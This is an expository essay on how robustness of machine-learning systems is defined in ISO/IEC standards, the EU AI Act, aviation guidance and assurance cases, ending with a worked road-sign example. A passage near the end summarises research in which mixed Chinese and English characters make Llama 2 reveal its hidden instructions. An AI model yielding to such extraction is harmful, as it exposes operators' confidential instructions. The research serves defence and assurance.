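Read literally, the definition rules out nearly every useful system. A sign classifier can't maintain its 91% accuracy if someone puts a bag over every sign. But a program that ignores the picture and picks one of 17 labels at random satisfies the definition as long as it keeps running, because it is right one time in 17 under any conditions. In the relation that Freiesleben and Grote proposed, the definition sets the domain to all circumstances and the tolerance to zero.

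The report makes up for this with a procedure. An evaluator first states the robustness goals and the metrics for judging them, then plans and runs the tests and decides whether the system meets the goals. If it fails, the evaluator goes back to an earlier step, and may add goals or modify the metrics. Changing a metric is sensible when it was badly chosen, but this step also lets a company change the metrics until the system passes.

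ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 also uses "verification" to mean any confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system meets specified requirements. Test results count as evidence, so a system can be "verified" in this sense without a proof that it meets those requirements.

ISO/IEC 25059, *Software engineering — Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)* (2023), replaces "performance" with the narrower term "functional correctness", which means giving correct results with the needed precision. If fog makes a classifier ten times slower but no less accurate, its performance has arguably dropped but its functional correctness is unchanged.

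The standard also treats robustness as part of reliability and lists the circumstances in which a system has to be robust, including unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid inputs, external interference, and environmental conditions "encompassing generalization, resilience, reliability". Reliability therefore both includes robustness and is one of the conditions under which a system has to be robust. The list is a useful reminder of what to consider, but it sets no limit on any item. *Software engineering*, a draft second edition from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), keeps the definition word for word.

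### Domains, stability and sensitivity

ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods and comes much closer to a specification. It requires engineers to describe the *domain*, the set of inputs the network should handle, by clearly defined attributes. For a face detector, the domain might be images in which the face is at least 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70% visible.

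Engineers then state a property over the domain. One such property is *stability*, the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. They can check whether the output's variation stays below a given threshold, or look for the largest stable domain, much as Ruan and colleagues did with the maximum safe radius. In the standard's example of a local property, a picture of a car is correctly classified, and every rotation of it within 5 degrees must also be labeled "car". A tool such as VeriVis could check that. The 5 degrees are an illustration, and a company could choose 1 degree or 15 instead.

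The standard also describes global properties, which hold over all possible inputs, and mentions air traffic collision avoidance as a suitable case. The ACAS Xu properties fit that description because they set a required output for a whole range of distances and angles. They don't require every pair of nearby inputs to get the same label, so they avoid the problem with the obvious global definition, which forces a classifier to give all inputs the same label.

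The standards define *sensitivity* less carefully. ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines it as the extent to which the output varies when the input changes, so a very sensitive network's output should vary a lot. But the note below the definition describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which looks like a slip. A draft third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), describes sensitivity as the ability to keep outputs within a certain neighbourhood, or as the variation in the model's confidence. A contract that requires "low sensitivity" could therefore mean opposite things, depending on which part is used to interpret it.

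### Thresholds in the draft on statistical methods

The draft third part covers statistical methods and is stricter about procedure. Companies must specify the changes that the system should withstand, choose metrics that suit the task, set a threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing. They must also test meaningful combinations of changes, such as rain at dusk. In one method, testers measure performance under expected and unexpected conditions and call the system robust if performance drops by less than the threshold.

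A small drop in performance may only mean that a network was less accurate to begin with, as with the classifiers that Taori and colleagues compared. The company therefore needs a minimum performance as well as a maximum drop.

The draft distinguishes robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. For a recogniser of German as spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it. A change in the mix of inputs also counts as outside the domain. If the recogniser gets 95% of men's words right and 85% of women's, its average is 90% when half the speakers are men and 87% when a fifth are. With a threshold of 2 points, the recogniser would fail, even though neither it nor any speaker's experience of it has changed.

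The rule that the threshold must come first has a gap, because a company that sets none at the outset may set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". It can therefore see the system's performance before choosing the threshold. The main safeguard is then the written justification, and its value depends on whether anyone independent reads it.

Comments on the ISO/IEC draft closed on 27 March 2026 in Greece and on 6 April in Finland. CEN and CENELEC have already published European editions of TR 24029-1, as *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), and of 25059, as *Software engineering* (2024).

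| Document | Status | What should stay stable | Which changes count | How much loss is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24029-1 | Technical report, published 2021 | Performance; company picks the metric | Any; company picks the tests | Company decides, case by case |
| 25059 | Standard, published 2023; second edition in draft | Correctness of results | Any, with a list of broad kinds | No figure |
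| 24029-2 | Standard, published 2023 | The stated property, such as stability | Company describes the domain by bounded attributes | Company writes it into the property |
| 24029-3 | Draft, December 2025 | Performance, or a stated behaviour | Company specifies and justifies them | Company sets and justifies a threshold |

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems according to the risk they pose. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps diagnose disease. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must design it to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its lifecycle.

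The Act's definitions don't include robustness. Article 15(4) comes closest by requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. An X-ray network that misreads damaged images could therefore comply if the software around it detects the damage and sends the image to a radiologist. For systems that continue to learn in use, the same paragraph requires measures against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later decisions.

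The fifth paragraph covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, together with attacks on the training data. Under the Act, a perturbation designed by an attacker is therefore a security problem, while 25059 classifies adversarial inputs under robustness. A proof of local robustness could support a claim of either security or robustness, because it covers every input in the neighbourhood, regardless of its source.

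Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no metric, radius or threshold for robustness, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Articles 9 and 13 do more to make robustness checkable. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Providers must therefore define what robustness means for their own system, but the Act doesn't say how demanding that definition has to be.

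These duties don't apply yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

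Even then, Article 15 wouldn't apply directly to the sign recogniser in a car. Cars and aircraft have their own approval laws, and the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it makes new rules under those laws.

### The missing harmonised standard

European standards bodies are supposed to supply the details in harmonised standards, which they write at the Commission's request. Providers can comply in other ways, but if they follow a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* lists accuracy and robustness as separate items in the Commission's request.

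The standards were originally due on 30 April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible for them, adopted "an exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up the work. They have since published a standard on quality management (Portail Qualité, 2026), but the robustness standard is much further behind.

An earlier overview from Portail Qualité puts accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of a planned standard, the *AI trustworthiness framework*. The German standards institute DIN now lists them separately, accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5, both with a start date of 4 August 2026. The robustness entry gives a planned number, EN 18229-5, but no draft. The committee has apparently split the old Part 2 and may well have kept some of its text, so the August date doesn't necessarily mean that it is starting from scratch.

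The new robustness part may still be late. For the second edition of 25059, CEN plans 16 months between the end of the public enquiry, in which national bodies comment on a full draft, and publication. The robustness part would have to complete its enquiry and all later stages in the 16 months between August 2026 and December 2027. The faster procedure might make that possible, but providers could easily have to show "appropriate" robustness before a harmonised standard defines it.

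### The case for standards that depend on context

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards, once published, will still give providers too little guidance. They start by defining a system as robust if small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. This leaves open what counts as small and which output matters. Each answer raises further questions, such as which changes to consider and how much stability to require, until the definition fits only a particular case. They conclude that no general definition can be both complete and usable.

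Their first question, robustness *of what*, is about the performance metric. In one of their examples, a filter picks out videos that are safe for children. *Precision* is the share of the videos it shows that are harmless, and *recall* is the share of all harmless videos that it shows. Suppose there are 100 harmless videos, and the filter normally shows 90 of them plus one harmful one. If the videos are blurry, it shows only 60 harmless ones and no harmful ones. Recall falls from 90% to 60%, but precision rises from about 99% to 100%. The filter is therefore robust in precision, which matters to parents, but not in recall, which matters to the people who upload videos.

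The second question is robustness *to what*, meaning which changes the system must withstand. Tamponi and colleagues say the answer depends on the use case, the data and the model. The use case includes the task and the surroundings, so a system that reads CT scans may have to cope with different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses. The data determine what form a change can take, such as blur in a picture or a typo in a text. The model matters because designs have different weaknesses. For example, batch normalisation, a common training technique, often improves accuracy but makes some networks easier to attack.

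The third of these seems to belong elsewhere. A model's weaknesses are a good guide to where testers should look for failures. But if they also determined what the system has to withstand, two companies selling networks for the same job would face different requirements, and a hospital couldn't compare the two networks.

To show how much context matters, Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. One tested networks that detect kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The other took a network trained to detect signs of tuberculosis in Chinese chest X-rays and tested it on American ones. Both studies used the same measure of performance before and after the attacks or the switch to American images.

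This shows that researchers test similar systems in very different ways, but it doesn't show that the systems need different tests. The kidney cancer study also trained its model on one collection of slides and tested it on another, from a hospital in Aachen, so a shift between hospitals was a concern there too. A general standard that required both kinds of test might have suited both systems.

Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers of guidance. General standards would set shared principles and terms. Below these, standards for each domain, such as healthcare, would list the relevant perturbations, their causes and ways to reduce the harm. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics, benchmarks and *sandboxes*, which are supervised settings where companies can try out systems under realistic conditions. Providers could add methods and report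 what they learned, so the advice could change faster than a formal standard.

The paper calls for an "exhaustive" list of perturbations in each domain, but later says that nobody can identify every risk. Providers' contributions to the repository would be informative only, so a company that followed them wouldn't gain the presumption of conformity. Companies would have to rely mostly on the standards for each domain to show conformity.

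### The case for general wording

A single law has to cover both software that ranks job applicants and networks that read X-rays, and no metric suits both. If the Act had required every classifier to keep its answer unchanged when the input moves by an L∞ distance of up to 8/255, the rule would have no meaning for a system that reads CVs as text. For image classifiers, it would not cover fog or camera movement, and training to meet it could lower accuracy considerably, as it did in Ladner and colleagues' results.

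Fixed metrics can also become outdated quickly, since benchmarks can become obsolete within months, as Tamponi and colleagues acknowledge. Meanwhile, the standards for the AI Act are already more than a year past their first deadline. In a report they discuss, the Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a few general requirements, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary, but also expects the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider that combination hardly feasible.

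A general standard can't set the metric, the changes, the domain or the acceptable loss for every system, but it can require every provider to specify them. The draft of 24029-3 does most of this for neural networks. Some of the test methods it names, such as projected gradient descent, may become outdated, but providers would still have to specify the changes and justify a threshold.

But the answers may still be weak. One maker of X-ray software could allow a drop of 2 points across twenty scanner models, and another a drop of 10 points across two. If both document their reasons, both can follow the draft. A hospital could at least see the difference, which it couldn't do from the phrase "under any circumstances". To rule out the second maker's choice, someone would have to set a minimum specifically for X-ray software, so the argument for standards in each domain seems right here. General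 wording is a good choice for the law, but the standards should be more specific.

### Aviation

Aviation regulators already ask for more exact statements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that separates two properties which the ISO/IEC definition runs together. *Stability* of a trained model means that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output:

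‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⟹ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

This is essentially what Casadio and colleagues call standard robustness, with the roles of δ and ε swapped. *Robustness in adverse conditions* covers harder cases, such as fog or snow at the edge of what the system should handle, inputs unlike the training data, and adversarial inputs. A verifier can check the first property once someone has chosen δ and ε, but the second needs test cases and someone to judge whether there are enough of them.

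EASA expects applicants to show stability across the whole operational design domain, meaning all the conditions in which they intend the component to work. This can work for a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway, because its output can change gradually. For a network that outputs a label, it leads to the collapse described earlier, unless the applicant applies the requirement to the network's scores or leaves gaps between the classes.

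Even here, the applicant proposes δ and ε. The guidance sets the form of the statement and requires evidence for it, but it isn't binding and gives no radius that would suit every aircraft component. In 2019, the industry bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States began joint work on ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for developing and certifying aviation products that use AI. It is a process standard, covering the steps developers follow and the evidence they keep, so the values of δ and ε still have to come from an argument about the particular aircraft.

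## How a structured argument turns a vague claim into a definition

An aircraft maker that follows EASA's guidance has to justify its own values of δ and ε. Safety engineers' standard format for such a justification is an assurance case. It begins with the claim people care about, such as "the system is robust", and works down to evidence a reviewer can inspect. Choosing a definition is one of the steps, so engineers have to defend that choice as they would any other step.

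### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, from the London safety consultancy Adelard, describes a notation the firm developed for assurance cases. A *claim* is a statement that people can judge true or false, such as "All identified hazards are adequately managed in the hazard log". *Evidence* is a record of something people have observed or worked out, such as test results or a formal proof. An *argument* explains why some evidence, or a set of narrower claims, supports a broader claim. Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

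The notation is based on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed everyday arguments in the 1950s. In his best-known example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject. The conclusion depends on the unstated rule that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. Toulmin called this kind of rule a warrant. Someone who disputes the conclusion can question whether Harry was born in Bermuda, whether the rule is true, or whether it applies to Harry, since both his parents might have been foreigners.

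Safety engineers needed the same kind of link between their test results and their conclusions. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the idea to the 1970s, when safety cases began to include an explanation of how a system's design and tests combined to make it safe. In the 1990s, engineers started to organise that explanation around explicit claims. CAE and its main alternative, the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) from the University of York, both date from that decade.

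GSN calls claims *goals*, arguments *strategies* and evidence *solutions*. It also has *context* nodes, which sit beside a goal and often hold definitions. In a textbook example, the goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate, and the context nodes point to a definition of the system and a description of its operating role.

Users of GSN disagree about what a context node does. Patrick Graydon examined three interpretations, in which the node is used to assert that the real system matches the description, to add information, or to define a term. He recommends the last, so that readers treat the argument as if the definition replaced the term wherever it occurs. An engineer could then write "robust: keeps its label under L∞ changes of up to 8/255" in a context node and build a flawless argument below it without having to explain why 8/255 matters, because a definition used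 this way can't be false. GSN has a node for justifications, but it is optional.

### Concretion

Adelard co-founder Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby of SRI International developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter version of CAE. Every step must be one of five *building blocks*, which Bloomfield and Netkachova derived from the structure of real cases (*Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, 2014).

The *concretion* block turns a vague claim into a precise one. For example, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) replaces the claim that a system is correct with the claim that it satisfies its high-level requirements. Engineers might similarly replace "secure" with "secure against these specific threats". Unlike a GSN definition, the replacement needs a justification, which rests on a *side-claim*, a condition that must hold for the precise claim to be enough to support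 the vague one.

Take the hospital that uses a network to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. A concretion step might contain:

- *Vague claim:* the network is robust enough for use in this hospital.
- *Precise claim:* on each of five scanner models, the network's accuracy is at most three percentage points lower than on the hospital's main scanner.
- *Side-claim:* the hospital uses no other scanner models, a drop of three points would not harm patients, and no other change in the images matters.

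The step is acceptable if

side-claim and precise claim ⟹ vague claim

Testers can check the precise claim. The side-claim needs its own support, such as an inventory of the scanners and a study of how radiologists use the network's answers. Its last part, that no other change matters, is the hardest to support. The hospital might not have noticed that it was relying on this assumption if nobody had written it down.

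The precise claim has to imply the vague one, but the vague one doesn't have to imply the precise one. Concretion therefore catches definitions that are too weak but not ones that are too strict. If the hospital required accuracy to stay exactly the same on every scanner ever made, reviewers would readily accept that a network that met this requirement was robust, but no network would meet it. The need for evidence discourages overly strict definitions, because a weaker claim is easier to support. A workable definition has to be strong enough to justify the vague claim and weak enough for the system to meet it. Sometimes there may be no such definition, in which case the engineers have to change the system or claim less for it.

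The other four blocks connect the precise claim to the evidence.

| Block | What it does | Example | What the side-claim must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Supports a claim about one thing with a claim about another | A proof about a network with exact arithmetic supports a claim about the program that runs it | Rounding can't change the answer |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Testers check each of the five scanners separately | The list is complete, and the parts add up to the whole |
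| Calculation | Works out one quantity from others | A judge's flag rate and miss rate give an upper limit on the true failure rate | Someone measured the miss rate on similar responses |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a record to a claim about what it shows | A report shows that the network labelled 900 of 1,000 images correctly | The testers used the right network and ran the test properly |

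The side-claims prevent some tempting mistakes. For example, an aeroplane isn't safe just because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe, so an argument that splits a system into parts needs a side-claim about how the parts work together.

Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what evidence *is* from what it *means*. In one of their examples, an analyst has a report that a system passed N tests and wants to conclude that the system is reliable. But almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count, so the analyst has to change the claim to "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures", where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. If the report doesn't support the new claim, it isn't good evidence of reliability.

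### Why each step should be deductive

A step is deductive if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and inductive if the premises only make the conclusion more likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive where possible.

In an example by Michael Holloway, a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The case for Tim has four parts: he has met all the legal requirements, he hasn't had an accident, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing in his life is likely to make him drive worse than usual. These are good reasons, but all four could be true of someone who has never driven at night.

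To make the step deductive, someone would have to add a side-claim that any driver who meets these four conditions is safe. The father can then see what he is being asked to believe, and he may well reject it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if premises only suggest a conclusion, either the reasoning is wrong or a premise is missing. Their 2020 manifesto says doubts have "nowhere to hide" when the steps are deductive.

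They think specialists should develop a separate "theory of driving safety by young men". The case about Tim would cite this theory and argue only that it applies to him, instead of containing everything known about young drivers. For robustness, such a theory might establish how much blur people can tolerate when they read road signs, based on experiments like those of Hu and colleagues, and many companies could cite it. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that standards bodies should deliver theories instead of guidelines. This would help companies that follow the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, which requires them to justify a threshold but doesn't supply the justification.

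A deductive assurance case is weaker than a mathematical proof because its premises are plausible, not certain. Software can check that the claim one step supports is the same claim the next step uses. But Bloomfield and Rushby's tool treats each claim as a single unit and doesn't interpret it, so people have to judge whether each step is convincing. If nobody can make a step deductive, Bloomfield and Rushby allow an inductive one, as long as the case marks the gap.

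### Defeaters

A reviewer who doubts a step can attach a *defeater*, a recorded reason why the step or claim may be wrong. A defeater can start as vaguely as "I think there is something wrong here", but someone has to investigate it. In the meantime, the claim in doubt counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the tree (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*).

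Suppose a radiologist attaches this defeater to the hospital's concretion step: "Average accuracy could hold up while accuracy for patients with pacemakers collapses." The testers go back to their results. On one scanner, accuracy has fallen from 90% to 89% overall, but from 88% to 60% for patients with pacemakers. The defeater is *sustained*, so the hospital has to change something:

- It can strengthen the precise claim by applying the three-point limit to patients with pacemakers separately. The network then fails, and someone has to retrain it.
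- It can weaken the vague claim to "robust enough for patients without pacemakers" and send the other X-rays straight to a radiologist.
- It can accept the problem as a *residual risk*. Bloomfield and colleagues allow this only for insignificant risks, which would be hard to argue for a drop of 28 points.

If the results had shown no such drop, the defeater would have been *refuted*. The hospital could keep it in the case as a comment, so that anyone with the same worry could find the answer. A refutation needs new evidence or reasoning, because a second defeater that merely denies the first restates the original claim.

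A defeater can undo a lot of work if it succeeds near the top of the tree. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a challenge to a concretion step just below the main claim suggests that the whole case is establishing the wrong claim. Their software passes doubts only upwards, so people must work out which lower parts to change. Some evidence may remain useful, such as the hospital's original test results, which are still valid for patients in general.

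### What the argument adds to a formula

The VNN-LIB file for the linear classifier limits the first input to between 0.85 and 1.15 but doesn't explain why the radius is 0.15. Suppose the engineers chose it because the sensor's error never exceeds 0.15. In an assurance case, this reason would be part of the side-claim, with calibration records as evidence. If the company later buys a cheaper sensor with errors of up to 0.2, an engineer who updates the calibration records can follow the argument up to the definition and see that the radius is now too small. Someone with only the file and the proof would have no reason to suspect a problem, because the proof is still correct.

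The argument also ties each definition to a particular claim. A proof at a radius of 2/255 may support a claim about camera noise, but it barely supports the claim that attackers can't change the answer, because an attacker doesn't have to stay within that radius. The TIGARS report by Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommends that new specifications for machine learning contribute to an assurance case.

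A structured argument also makes gaps easier to see, because software can find any unfinished claim, meaning one with no subclaims or evidence below it. If a team weakens φ after a failure, it has to argue again that the weaker property is enough to support the vague claim. For the collision-avoidance networks, engineers could record the counterexamples to property 2 as a defeater, and reviewers could then check whether a weaker replacement still ruled out dangerous behaviour.

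However, an assurance case doesn't produce the formula. Someone still has to think of the three-point limit or the radius of 0.15. A case can also be muddled. Bloomfield and Rushby report that many assurance arguments use words inconsistently. If "robust" means resistant to attack at the top of the tree and tolerant of noise further down, the argument fails even if all the boxes connect.

### A machine-readable version for language models

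One way to fix inconsistent wording is to translate the claims into a form that software can compare. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) mention experiments in which a language model rewrites each claim as an object, a property and an environment, so that another program can analyse its meaning. These three parts correspond closely to the system S, property φ and environment E that verification requires.

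*Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea to attacks on language models. An *ontology* is a formal vocabulary of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. It lets software store facts as three-part statements, such as "this attack – has success rate – 0.5".

Their ontology links two networks of such statements. The first describes attacks, defences and the model's application. The second describes the goals, strategies and solutions of a GSN assurance case, and includes attacks as counterclaims. A claim about a defence can therefore refer directly to a measured value, which engineers can update when new test results arrive.

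In the first example, an attacker uses a string of mixed Chinese and English characters to make a version of Llama 2 reveal its hidden instructions. The ontology records the model, the type of attack, the characters it needs and how often it succeeds. Engineers might filter out risky characters immediately, adjust the filter after some experiments, and eventually retrain the model.

In the second example, a user makes a harmless request for a model to translate a factorial program from C++ to Python, but the translation may contain a security flaw that the user doesn't notice. The assurance case splits robustness into claims about three defences. An input filter looks for prompts that are very unlike the model's training data. Two output checks look for malicious commands and for code that doesn't validate user input.

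Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues describe this as research in progress. They use a deliberately simple code example and leave tests on real applications for later work. People still have to formalise the arguments and the ontology by hand.

A more basic limitation is that a success rate of 0.5 doesn't show whether a model is "robust enough" until someone sets a threshold, and updating the number automatically doesn't set one. An engineer could add a concretion step with a precise claim such as "no attack in the ontology succeeds more than 1% of the time". The side-claim would then have to cover attacks that aren't in the ontology, which is difficult in such a fast-moving field. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues mention a then-recent attack, spread over several turns of a conversation, that would force engineers to redesign their defences.

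### Does the side-claim just move the problem?

Anyone can make a concretion step deductive by adding the side-claim "if the precise claim is true, so is the vague one". All the uncertainty is then in the side-claim. One could object that this doesn't answer the hard question of whether the definition is a good one.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that people have to judge each step. They quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who wrote that whether a formal specification does something useful "is an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument". Their method is meant to show where people use judgement and what that judgement depends on. A side-claim that just repeats the step doesn't show this, so reviewers should reject it. The hospital's side-claim is more useful because a reviewer can check the list of scanners without being an expert on neural networks.

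Estimating how much depends on the definition can also help. Suppose a proof gives engineers 99.9% confidence in the precise claim, but they are only 70% confident in the side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest two ways to combine these figures. Multiplying them gives 0.999 × 0.7, or about 69.9%. A more cautious method adds the doubts, 0.1% and 30%, which also leaves 69.9%. A better verifier could raise the result by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so the engineers would do better to spend their time on the definition.

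Such figures should be treated with caution. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case and got implausible results from every one by altering the inventors' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that those methods fail because they try to measure the quality of the reasoning and the strength of the evidence at the same time. They therefore calculate confidence only after people have accepted the reasoning. In 2024 they still planned to test their method on Graydon and Holloway's examples. The calculation above seems safe for finding the weakest part of an argument, but it would be unwise to tell a regulator that a system is "69.9% certain" to be robust.

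### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The company that writes an assurance case usually wants to sell the system. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and a prominent critic of safety cases, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A company could also bias the definition by testing its network first, writing a definition that fits the results, and finding a sympathetic expert to support the side-claim.

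Bloomfield and Rushby call confirmation bias "a natural concern" and suggest several countermeasures. Developers should look for defeaters throughout the project, and a separate team could write a *countercase*, which argues that the main claim is false. Reviewers should also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure of this, which the Bloomfield and Rushby manifesto takes from the philosophy of science, is

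(a − b)/(a + b)

where a is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and b is its probability if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence and close to 0 for evidence that reveals nothing.

This would help to expose the weakness of the random sampling that Casadio and colleagues tried, which made fragile networks look almost perfectly robust. Suppose a robust network always passes such a test and a fragile one passes 98% of the time. The measure is then 0.02/1.98, or about 0.01. If the testers instead use a strong attack that every robust network survives but only 20% of fragile ones do, the measure is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. A company can report a pass in both cases, but only the second pass gives much evidence that its network is robust.

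These measures make self-deception harder, but a company that wants to mislead can get around them by raising weak objections to its own case and refuting them all. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the number of resolved defeaters is easy to inflate in this way, and that outside reviewers usually take part only occasionally, mostly towards the end. Guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) includes a paper on avoiding bias in assurance cases, so practitioners evidently still regard bias as a problem. The best safeguard is probably a reviewer who benefits from finding faults, such as the hospital's radiologists, who will have to correct the network's mistakes.

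### Do assurance cases lead to better decisions?

There is little direct evidence that structured arguments make claims more precise. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby reported "some success" using the ideas behind Assurance 2.0 in research projects and in training engineers and managers, and planned to evaluate the approach. Bloomfield and Netkachova say only that the building blocks might make claims more precise. These researchers also developed the method, and Adelard sells software for writing assurance cases.

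A fairly simple experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same test results and the same inadequate definition of robustness, one group in an ordinary report and the other in an assurance case, and count how many people in each group notice the bad definition. Reviewers given the assurance case wouldn't necessarily notice it more often. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that these arguments can easily become overwhelmingly large, and a reviewer might miss a bad definition among hundreds of boxes.

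A further difficulty with neural networks is that it may be impossible to work out why they are safe or robust. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an assurance case can only set out the reasons, which have to come from the system's design. Engineers assessing an existing component can often find the reasons afterwards, but a trained network lacks the kind of structure they would need to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby say they have seen assurance cases "floundering" when people apply them to autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

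A verifier can fill part of this gap, since a proof about a network doesn't require anyone to understand why the network works. But the proof covers only properties that someone can write down and a tool can check. For everything else, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest designing the system so that the component needs little or no trust. The hospital could have a radiologist read every X-ray before seeing the network's answer, and use the network only to flag cases for a second look. The precise claim would then be about how often the radiologist and the network together miss a case, so the network could be much less robust.

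## A worked example: from "the sign recogniser is robust" to a checkable claim

In this fictional example, a company makes software that reads road signs. A camera in the car finds a sign and cuts out a picture of it, and a neural network gives each of 17 labels a score, with the scores adding up to 1. The company claims in its brochure that "the sign recogniser is robust", and a car maker wants evidence.

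### Starting from the car

The engineers begin with what could go wrong on the road, as the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* recommends (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). AMLAS explains how to write a safety case, an assurance case about safety, for a component that uses machine learning. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

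In the first two stages, engineers work out the component's share of a system safety requirement, without yet mentioning machine learning, and then translate that share into something they can measure on a network. In one of the guidance's examples, a component must identify pedestrians at a crossing "in their correct position" when the car is 50 metres away. For the network, this means that the box it draws around each pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS always bases these requirements on the network's performance and robustness. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) is a later journal version of AMLAS.

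The invented car needs about 40 metres to brake comfortably to a stop from 50 km/h, so its recogniser must read a stop sign correctly from 40 metres away. The company wants the recogniser to keep doing this for the ten years that a typical car is in use, and calls this "robust". To make the claim checkable, the engineers have to decide what must stay stable, against which changes, over which inputs and with what tolerance.

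### What must stay stable

The engineers first require the network to give the right label, not just a consistent one. Their side-claim is that the rest of the car uses only the label.

Someone from the braking team attaches a defeater: "Our software ignores any label that scores below 0.9." This is true, so the engineers change the definition to require a score of at least 0.9 for the Stop label. The new condition implies the old one because the scores add up to 1.

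### Against which changes

The engineers choose rotations of up to 5 degrees either way and brightness changes of up to 20%. They have to support the side-claim that, over ten years, the picture of any given sign will tilt by at most 5 degrees as the camera works loose, its brightness will change by at most 20%, and nothing else about it will change enough to matter.

Inspections of old cars support the 5 degrees. But a road engineer objects that signs fade, and that faded signs fall outside the brightness range. Photographs of 200 signs of known age confirm this. Fading makes red paint much paler but hardly affects white lettering, so no single change in brightness can imitate it. The engineers add a third kind of change, which moves every pixel value v part of the way towards white:

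v → v + f × (1 − v)

They let f go up to 0.3. The green value of a pixel in the red paint can then rise from 0.15 to 0.405, while a value of 0.90 in the white lettering rises only to 0.93. The formula also makes the background paler, which real fading doesn't do. The side-claim now has to include the assumption that the paler background makes no difference to the network.

### Over which inputs

At first, the claim covers every sign the car meets in daylight, weighted by how often each type appears. The side-claim is that the car doesn't rely on the recogniser after dark, and that mistakes are equally serious for every type of sign.

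A reviewer points out that only one in 250 signs in the company's recordings is a stop sign, so a network that misread every stop sign could still be robust at 99.6% of inputs. The engineers therefore restrict this claim to stop signs and write separate claims for the other types. They need the other claims too, because a network that answers Stop to every picture would satisfy the claim about stop signs.

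### With what tolerance

Under the company's hazard analysis, the car may miss at most one stop sign in 10,000. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) list several principles for choosing such a target, and consider a comparison with average human performance promising. To divide the target among components, they use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure.

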